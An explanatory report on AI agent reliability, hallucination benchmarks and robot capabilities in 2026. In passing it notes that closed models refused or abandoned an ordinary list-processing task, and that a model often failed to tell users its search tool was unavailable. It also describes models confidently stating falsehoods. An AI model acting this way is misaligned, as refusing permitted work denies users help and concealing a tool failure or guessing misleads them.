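Because an error makes the next step more likely to be wrong, a run that has already gone wrong tends to get worse, but errors are also concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Suppose a tenth of all steps are wrong and a run has 28 steps, the average for the software tasks in the study. If errors were independent, only 5% of runs would be free of mistakes. If a step were 12 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step, 24% would be.

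Agents can also repair their mistakes. In the same study, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. If that rate applied to the 100-step task at 99% per step, the success rate would rise from 37% to 56%. Repair depended heavily on outside feedback. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered when the environment exposed them. Command-line agents more often noticed the error but did not recover. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it.

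In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also conclude that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. LeCun's formula therefore poorly describes an agent whose tests keep failing until the program works, but it better describes one whose mistakes produce no visible sign. The 30.5% recovery rate comes from a mixture of models and mostly from existing collections of runs, so it shouldn't be read as the rate of any current model.

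A separate checker can help. Rahman's team trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several runs. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. The team also tested six larger general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best of them found the first mistake in less than a third of the runs.

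### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons are another way to test the compounding argument. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. The chance of success on a task of length t would then be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. It falls to 80% at t = 0.223/λ and to 50% at t = 0.693/λ, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

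| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | Any | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (old suite) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old suite) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Time Horizon 1.1, first estimate) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Time Horizon 1.1) | Roughly 16 hours | About 4 hours | 0.25 |

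If Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate, it would have passed 94% of tasks that take people 27 minutes and 10% of tasks that take them 16 hours. METR's curve gives 80% and about 33%, so the model did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant rate predicts. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for a model. Some short tasks need a skill it lacks, and some long ones consist of many steps that are easy for it.

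The curve mixes differences between tasks with differences between runs of the same task. An 80% success rate could mean that a model passes 80% of the tasks every time and always fails the rest, or that it passes each task on 80% of runs. The first model would be much easier to use safely. Telling the two apart requires running each task repeatedly.

The most recent pair of values, for Mythos Preview, comes closer to a constant rate. Naam read its 80% horizon from METR's chart. But its 50% horizon of 16 hours was at the limit of what the suite could measure, so the true ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon may be lower. METR (2026) also warns that the results have become more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is why Opus 4.6 now has a horizon of about 12 hours.

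Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. Assuming a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon, the length of task it would complete 99% of the time, is about four minutes. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and a handful of faulty tasks could decide the result of a test at that level. Still, a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task someone could hand over without checking.

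### Reliability tests from 2026

Of three studies that tested reliability directly in 2026, only the one by Rabanser and colleagues covered leading commercial models. It tested 15 models released over two years, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, doing every task five times. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks, which contained errors. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the models how confident they were.

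Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But on GAIA, confidence scores didn't become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. Many were still sensitive to wording, and models handled broken tools better than rephrased requests.

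The flat overall score partly reflects how the study defines reliability. It scores the consistency of results on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent gets 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the improved version. The overall score also falls if an agent takes different steps or uses different amounts of computing on each run, even if every answer is correct. An auditor might care about that, but a passenger waiting for a refund wouldn't.

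Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from ability because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. That is a good reason to report both, but their overall score doesn't show that agents have failed to become more useful. The measure can also score agents slightly too high. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average, not 0.

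The other two studies tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Khanal and colleagues ran ten of them on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Across 23,392 runs, success fell from 76.3% to 52.1% as tasks got longer. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished work, software scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44, but document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Giving the agents a memory for notes didn't improve any model's score on long tasks.

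Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, gave seven models the simpler task of working through a long list, for example by sorting the identifiers on each line, and writing out every result. When the combined length of input and output rose from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 90.9% to 55.4% of items correct. It completed 41 of the 240 longest documents without a mistake.

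Models often performed the right operation on the wrong data, such as correctly sorting a list that didn't match the line they were working on. They could evidently do the task but failed to keep track of their position in the data. Errors also clustered. If errors were independent, a model that got each item right 99% of the time would complete a list of 1,000 items perfectly only about once in 23,000 attempts.

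These results are mainly evidence about a bare network that has to produce every line itself, and they don't show that current agents fail at long lists. The researchers switched off reasoning wherever they could, and they left out closed models, which often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. An agent with a code interpreter could write a short program to sort the list.

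### Is there a ceiling that no model can pass?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, claims that every task has a reliability ceiling, whatever the size or design of the model. The ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

where X is the input and Y is the desired output. H(Y), the entropy, measures in bits how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the input. I(X; Y), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the input removes.

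Suppose a passenger asks for "my usual seat", and half of all passengers mean a window seat and half an aisle seat. The answer has one bit of uncertainty and the message removes none of it, so the ceiling is 0. If the message also lists the passenger's past bookings, the ceiling rises to 1. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result which implies that processing can't add information that the message doesn't contain.

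The theorem assumes that the model's only input is X, and that any randomness in its output is unrelated to the missing facts. These assumptions are reasonable for a single reply. An agent that looks up past bookings or asks the passenger a question gets a new input, and Majumdar proves that extra context can raise the ceiling. He also finds that using a perfect checker at intervals can reduce the errors that build up in a long output.

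The ceiling applies to anyone who gets the same message, including a human clerk. Majumdar himself puts the ceiling at 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, provided that code counts as correct whenever it works. Missing facts lower the ceiling only until someone supplies them. The gap is permanent only where the right answer depends on taste, as in creative writing.

R* is also not a success rate. A clerk who always books an aisle seat is right half the time, even though the ceiling for that request is 0. Similarly, many different poems might please a reader who couldn't have said in advance which one they wanted.

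Majumdar offers some evidence from benchmarks. Top scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum, while mathematics tests with exact checkers have levelled off close to it. But he judges whether scores have levelled off by how close the top five are, and they could also be close because developers have put less effort into training models to write. His theorem sets a limit for ambiguous requests, and it gives no reason to think deep learning can't become reliable at clear ones.

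### How often people get it wrong

People make mistakes too, so perfection would be an unfair standard. In a study published in 2003, Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues checked 4,481 prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies and found 77 errors, a rate of 1.7%. Five of the errors were clinically important, or about one in every 900 prescriptions. HEART, a method engineers use to estimate human error, uses a rate of about one mistake in 50 for quick routine work and one in 2,500 for a highly practised task under the best conditions.

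People do much worse on hard, unfamiliar work. Kwa and colleagues reported that nearly half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks failed. A 50% success rate on such tasks therefore doesn't prove that an agent is less reliable than a person. Agents compare less favorably with people on short, routine work, where people rarely fail.

Employers also organise work so that one person catches another's mistakes. For example, a pharmacist may check what a technician has prepared. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss some of the same mistakes, so having one check the other may catch fewer errors than having one person check another.

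### A test for airline refunds

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim has to specify the user, the conditions of use and what counts as a failure. In an old study of IBM software, for example, about a third of the recorded faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Similarly, a benchmark of difficult cases can reveal many weaknesses without showing how often customers would encounter them.

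Airline refunds would make a good test because mistakes cost money and auditors can usually determine the right answer. An airline would draw 10,000 past requests at random, so common and rare problems would appear as often as they do in practice. The agent would handle them in a copy of the booking system, with nobody approving its decisions. Experienced staff would handle the same requests, and independent auditors would judge both sets of results without knowing which was which. The sample would exclude attempts to trick the agent, since resisting them is a separate claim.

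To overturn the claim for this job, the agent would need an overall error rate no higher than the staff's and no more than four serious errors in 10,000 requests, such as paying the wrong person or rejecting a valid claim worth over $100. That result would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. An agent with a true rate of one in 5,000 would meet this limit on serious errors about 95% of the time. The agent could refer at most 5% of requests to a person, because without a cap it could pass by avoiding every difficult case.

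The airline would also submit 1,000 of the requests eight times each, worded differently each time. The agent would have to get all eight versions right for at least 980 of the requests. If every request were equally hard and the runs were independent, the agent would have to succeed on about 99.75% of runs. The developer would have to repeat the whole test after any substantial change to the model or its scaffold, because the new version might fail on requests that the old one handled.

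## Stating falsehoods as fact

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it looks just like a true one. Current language models answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, but they still hallucinate at a low, persistent rate and can't reliably identify which of their answers are wrong. Marcus warned in 2018 that a network's answers often cannot be fully trusted. People still often say that language models cannot be trusted on facts, but that is now too strong as a general statement.

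### A birthday that appears once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

A model trained to predict text learns from many biographies that a date follows the words "was born on". But no pattern in the language links a particular date to a particular person, so the model has to memorise each one. Einstein's birthday appears often enough in the training text for the model to memorise it. An obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary, and a single example changes the weights very little. When someone asks for that birthday, the model spreads its probability over many dates and the software picks one of them. The answer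 sounds as confident as the one about Einstein because biographers state birthdays flatly and rarely write that they don't know the date.

### Why fitting the text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether statements are valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then says that

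share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model's output passes the 1/E threshold and how often the training text does.

For any one person, one birthday is correct and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the date gives each day a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct one, and gets half the test wrong. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is consistent with random guessing, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

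A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is very large because its output looks nothing like the training text. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could predict the text better by rescaling some of its probabilities. So a model that fits its training text well will state some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Real text does contain falsehoods, which probably leads the model to state more of them.

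The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many errors to expect. Suppose 20% of birthday mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next mention would be of someone whose birthday had not yet appeared is then also about 20%, by a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. A base model, which has had no training beyond predicting text, should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact theorem subtracts a margin that depends on the sample size, which lowers the minimum to about 18% for 100 million mentions.

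That estimate assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is true of birthdays but less true of birthplaces, since a name is often a clue to where someone was born. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory counted anything missing from the source documents as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors directly.

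Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three in all ten attempts. The question contains the answer, but the model reads the word as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Grading that rewards guesses

The theorem covers base models, but developers could train a finished chatbot to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

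Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer the other 40. If it guesses, it averages a score of 70 but also makes an average of 30 false statements. A developer who wants to lead the rankings will prefer the model that guesses.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The paper's text gives two, which doesn't match its own formula.) If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

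p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is above 75%. The model that guessed on all 40 questions would now score 70 − 90, or −20, while the one that declined would still score 60.

The rule rewards honesty, but a model can follow it only if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model that estimates 80% when it is right 60% of the time will keep guessing and lose points. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards, so training can damage this ability as well as improve it.

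Some testers have partly adopted the idea. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now counts false answers separately in its main index, though with half the weight it gives to accuracy. In its version of a legal-work test, a document with one material hallucination gets no credit, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai's team proposed telling the model a confidence threshold, but neither test does so.

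### What the inevitability theorem proves

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim that no training method can ever eliminate hallucination. They imagine a function f that gives the only correct answer to every question. They count a model as hallucinating if, however long it trains, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It sets up a table with one row for each model at each stage of its training and one column for each question. It then defines f to contradict the model in the first row on the first question, the model in the second row on the second question, and so on.

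| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer under f | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong about the answer in bold, and the same happens however long the list is. Xu and colleagues also show that every model can be wrong infinitely often, by making f contradict the first model on every question, the second model on every question from the second onwards, and so on. A list can contain a single model, so the result applies to anything a computer can run.

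The proof is sound, but f is constructed to differ from every model on the list, and the argument doesn't show that f resembles history, medicine or any other subject people ask about. A pocket calculator also "hallucinates" in this sense, because some function differs from the one it calculates. Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven between one and a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. Like Majumdar's reliability ceiling, the theorem gives no reason to expect frequent errors on clear questions.

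The theorem also counts "I don't know" as an error, because f allows only one answer. But a person who asks for a birthday would much rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong date. Kalai's team points out that a program with a database, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful. A model with a search tool is still a computer program, so it would still get some contrived f wrong, but it can look up an actual birthday that its weights do not contain.

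### Answering from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how often models give a false answer rather than no answer. It has 3,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, and allows no tools. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. Scores on the public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models, which makes it unlikely that memorised test answers explain the results.

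The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each model. The results for the first two models are from November. Those for GPT-5.5 are from April, when it took an older and somewhat easier set of questions. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published scores, and a row can add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
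|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score. A user who can check each answer may prefer Fable for its additional correct answers, but one who can't should prefer Carbon. Even Carbon gets about one in 14 of its definite answers wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes the same trade-off in GPT-5.5, which gave more correct answers than its rivals but was less likely to decline a question it couldn't answer.

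Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. A model can lower this rate just by declining to answer more often. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as the best on this measure, at 1%. It had declined, or only partly answered, the other 99% of the questions it didn't get right. Among the leading developers' models, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, at 4%, but its net score implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

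Models have improved, however. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The best net score rose from 33 in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, to 54 in November, even though the newer version of the test had dropped the questions that most models could already answer.

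In Anthropic's own results, Claude Mythos Preview's answers were cautious. On a multilingual test of facts, it replied "unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the model's system card, so it was right at most 32.7% of the time.

### Answering with search

Web search nearly solves the problem for short questions with a single well-documented answer. GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of such questions, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason for building a harder test.

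HalluHard tests models with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its claims. A judging program splits each reply into single claims, finds the cited source and reads the full text, except in the programming questions. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", while the paper says the test's answers should not change over time.

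Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, about 30% with search and 60% without. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a failure rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Both models came out in late 2025, and their successors probably do better.

The 30% may also overstate the number of falsehoods. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a failure, and the judging program disagreed with human judges about whether the source supported the claim in about 12% of cases. Two human judges disagreed with each other in 7.5%. The rate covers only the claims a model makes, so it leaves out abstentions. But search clearly did not stop models from adding details that their sources lack, and these errors are hard to notice because the link leads to a real and relevant document. Errors also became more common later in the conversations, as models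 built on their earlier mistakes.

Google's FACTS benchmark separately scores answers from memory and answers with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts pose different tasks, so the differences are only a rough measure of how much search helps. Still, the scores suggest that search helps most when a model can answer little from memory, and that many errors remain even with search.

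### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any factual error in its reply, and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are likely to cause hallucinations, and it expects the rate in normal use to be much lower.

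This is a sensible way to find difficult questions, but it makes the comparison with older models less fair because the test consists of questions those models got wrong. A new model could score better even if it made just as many mistakes on other questions. Users also flag only the errors they notice.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the published rates changed within hours of the launch. Astra's fell from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and both later returned to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run. This is plausible, but an uncertainty of a few points is very large for a rate of 4.2%.

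Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items, which determines how precise the 4.2% figure is. If there were 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 errors, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 3% to above 6%. The improvement over Sol is easier to believe than the exact figures, because independent results also favour Astra, which had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience in September.

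The system card also describes a simpler test of honesty. OpenAI gave each model a task that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that the tool was unavailable.

### Error and abstention rates that would overturn the claim

The original complaint, that deep learning systems "cannot be trusted on facts", fitted models such as GPT-3, which gave Hofstadter a record time for walking across the English Channel. It no longer fits systems that answer about 95% of SimpleQA correctly. A narrower claim still stands, that systems make false statements at a persistent rate and can't reliably tell when they are doing so. Gemini 4 Carbon comes closest to refuting this, but it declines or only partly answers more than a third of the questions.

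For a system with search, a good test would have 10,000 new questions that real users had asked. Specialists with a good library would have found answers to 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 would have no answer that anyone could find, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. The system would have to meet two limits:

- Errors: no more than 12 of the 10,000 replies contain a false statement, including any invented answer to an unanswerable question. This would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 500.
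- Abstentions: the system declines no more than 5% of the 9,000 answerable questions.

Other specialists would answer the same questions, and judges would mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the specialists made more than 12 errors, their total would become the limit.

A bare network can't look anything up, so it should be allowed to decline more questions. It would overturn the claim if it matched the best current accuracy of 68% on AA-Omniscience's private questions and got no more than 1% wrong, which would let it decline up to 32%. Fable 5.1 already reaches that accuracy, but its error rate is 22 times the limit. Carbon's error rate is about five times the limit.

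## Physical work in unfamiliar places

At the end of 2026, no learned robot can do ordinary household or trade work in an unfamiliar place as quickly and reliably as a person. Reliability matters because some physical mistakes, such as breaking a glass, cannot be undone. The stronger claim that learned robots can work only in rooms where they have trained no longer holds, because a few have tidied bedrooms and folded laundry in new homes, though slowly.

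### Why reading about a job is not enough

A chatbot can explain how to fry an egg, but its training text hardly ever records how hard a cook grips the pan. Robot developers have to collect such data themselves. Stanford HAI calls this the biggest constraint on robot models, because every example requires a physical robot or a detailed simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) reports that the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, roughly the number of hours one person works in a year.

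Handling objects also takes precision. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. It then has to grip the glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and a camera gives little information about force. The robot also can't spend long computing each movement, because, as the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7* explains, an arm needs smooth, continuous control while objects slip and new images arrive.

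Much of agents' success at long programming tasks comes from fixing their own mistakes. A robot can correct some mistakes, such as dropping a towel, but it can't undo others, such as overcooking pasta.

### From camera images to movements

Most current robot models join a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to a smaller network that outputs movements. For example, π0.7, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, combines a language model of 4 billion weights with an "action expert" of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model that Larchenko's team built has a similar design. It takes images from three cameras, outputs the next 30 settings for the robot's base, torso, arms and grippers, which is about a second of movement, and then repeats with new images.

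The action expert can't simply learn the average of the movements people demonstrate. If half of them reach around the left side of a vase and half around the right, the average goes through the vase. Many robot models therefore use flow matching, which turns random numbers into one plausible movement. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

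Here t is a number between 0 and 1. The network gets x, t and the camera images, and learns to predict ε − a. Suppose the correct movement a is 4 centimetres, the noise ε is 10 and t is ½. Then x is 7 and the correct prediction is 6. Subtracting t times the prediction from x gives 7 − 3, or 4 centimetres. After training, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it in several small steps.

The demonstrations usually come from people who steer the robot by remote control. Because skilled operators make few mistakes, a robot that only imitates them learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, so the robot also learns from its own practice. Physical Intelligence said in November 2025 that practice had more than doubled how many times an hour its π*0.6 model completed some of its hardest tasks.

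### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking mixed items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
| In pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
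| Works in the lab with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |

Robots do best where small errors don't matter or where engineers can arrange the surroundings. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for business customers in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. But towels are much alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as they would take a person.

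Cooking was the task robots were furthest from doing in ordinary use. Professional chefs used a robot called Zippy to cook meat, but people peeled and cut the ingredients first. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

Videos often make robots look more capable than this. Rivière and Denain found that the home robot Neo, from the company 1X, did not appear to be acting on its own when it watered plants. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin in a training warehouse, but it didn't remove the bag from an indoor bin, close the bag or carry it outside. Companies often speed up their footage of bedroom tidying by as much as ten times. An hour-long, unedited video of a robot from the company Figure is better evidence. The robot sorted packages at about a quarter of a human worker's speed, with over 95% reliability by the company's count.

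### Homes outside the training data

The best evidence from unfamiliar homes comes from the company Physical Intelligence, whose paper *π0.5* (2025) calls generalization, rather than agility, the biggest challenge in robotics. The company trained the π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in others, where it put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds. It did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. The later π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

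Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can use kitchen appliances it has never encountered and can fold laundry with a type of robot for which there was no laundry data. The company describes this as the "first signs" of recombining skills to solve new problems. These are the developer's own results, and they don't show that the robot can work at human speed. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside customers in October, and it invites them to upload data and train the models further for their own robots, which would be unnecessary if a robot could start work anywhere.

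Nobody has published an independent trial that measures a robot's success rate and speed across many unfamiliar homes. Such a trial would also have to include difficult conditions. Rivière and Denain note that developers have not tested their robots with a nearly full dishwasher or with dried food.

### Where the 12% comes from

The AI Index reported in 2026 that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks". The figure comes from a simulated benchmark, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, whose *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the winning team of November 2025 fully completed 12.4% of tasks on the private test. The tasks are real only in that people want help with them. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, used a survey of 1,461 people to rank possible activities.

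The figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest completed 48.2% of attempts. He and Ye's team came second with 41.2%. The contest had grown from 50 tasks to 100, and the time limit had fallen from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. In its own tests, the team also completed 38.1% of attempts on the original 50 tasks, so easier new tasks don't explain the improvement.

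But the contest uses seven simulated houses and provides 200 demonstrations of each task, so a score of 48.2% doesn't mean that a robot could do half the chores in a stranger's home. Larchenko's model receives a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of a written request, so it has no way to accept a new task. The human times also favor the robots, because they come from people steering a simulated robot, which is slower than doing the job by hand.

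The robots are also inconsistent. In its own tests, He's team had a success rate of 40.9%. The rate rises to 79.5% if we take the team's best-ever result on each test case, but a household needs one robot that succeeds nearly every time.

### A language model at the controls

The skill a language model learns from text does carry over to deciding what a robot should do. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compared π0.5 with Pigey, a system run by an agent, on a real robot arm. When the instructions named the object to move, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. When they only hinted at the object, for example by asking for the thing that controls a cursor, π0.5 failed all 20. Pigey succeeded in all 40 of its trials. The movements were short and simple, so the difference in results came mostly from knowledge.

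Some agents now also control a robot's movements. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose agent write programs for a physical robot, check the results through cameras and try again. Without training for the tasks, the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups.

GPT-6 Astra's results are more uneven. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested it on the robot benchmark RoboDojo without extra training. Astra averaged 22.48%, about three points more than the best publicly available robot model. It succeeded 60% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place, while no public model reached 1%. But it never succeeded at another task that the best robot model completed 90% of the time. Astra was also weaker on tasks that required precision, memory or many steps.

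Larchenko's team gave Astra 14 of the BEHAVIOR tasks. It averaged 0.639 on a scale that gives partial credit, compared with 0.108 for the team's own robot model. The team had chosen those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a random selection. He and colleagues describe another system in which Astra completed 37% of all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparing for and carrying out a task took more than 400 minutes on average, while the human demonstrations took about six. Language models have therefore weakened the argument that robots don't understand what people want, but not the argument that robots are too slow.

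### What driverless taxis prove

Driverless taxis show that learned systems can do physical work safely on a large scale. In late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 of them making around 450,000 trips a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other US cities. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million fully driverless rides that year.

Waymo's safety record also looks good. By September 2025 its cars had been in 8 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 198 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but its choice of method is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

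These taxis work in places that their operators have prepared. Waymo makes detailed maps of an area before it carries passengers there, and both companies have mostly chosen places with good weather. The AI Index adds that people can take over remotely when necessary, though Waymo says its remote staff give the car information when it needs help and don't drive it. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the public could first take driverless rides 11 years later.

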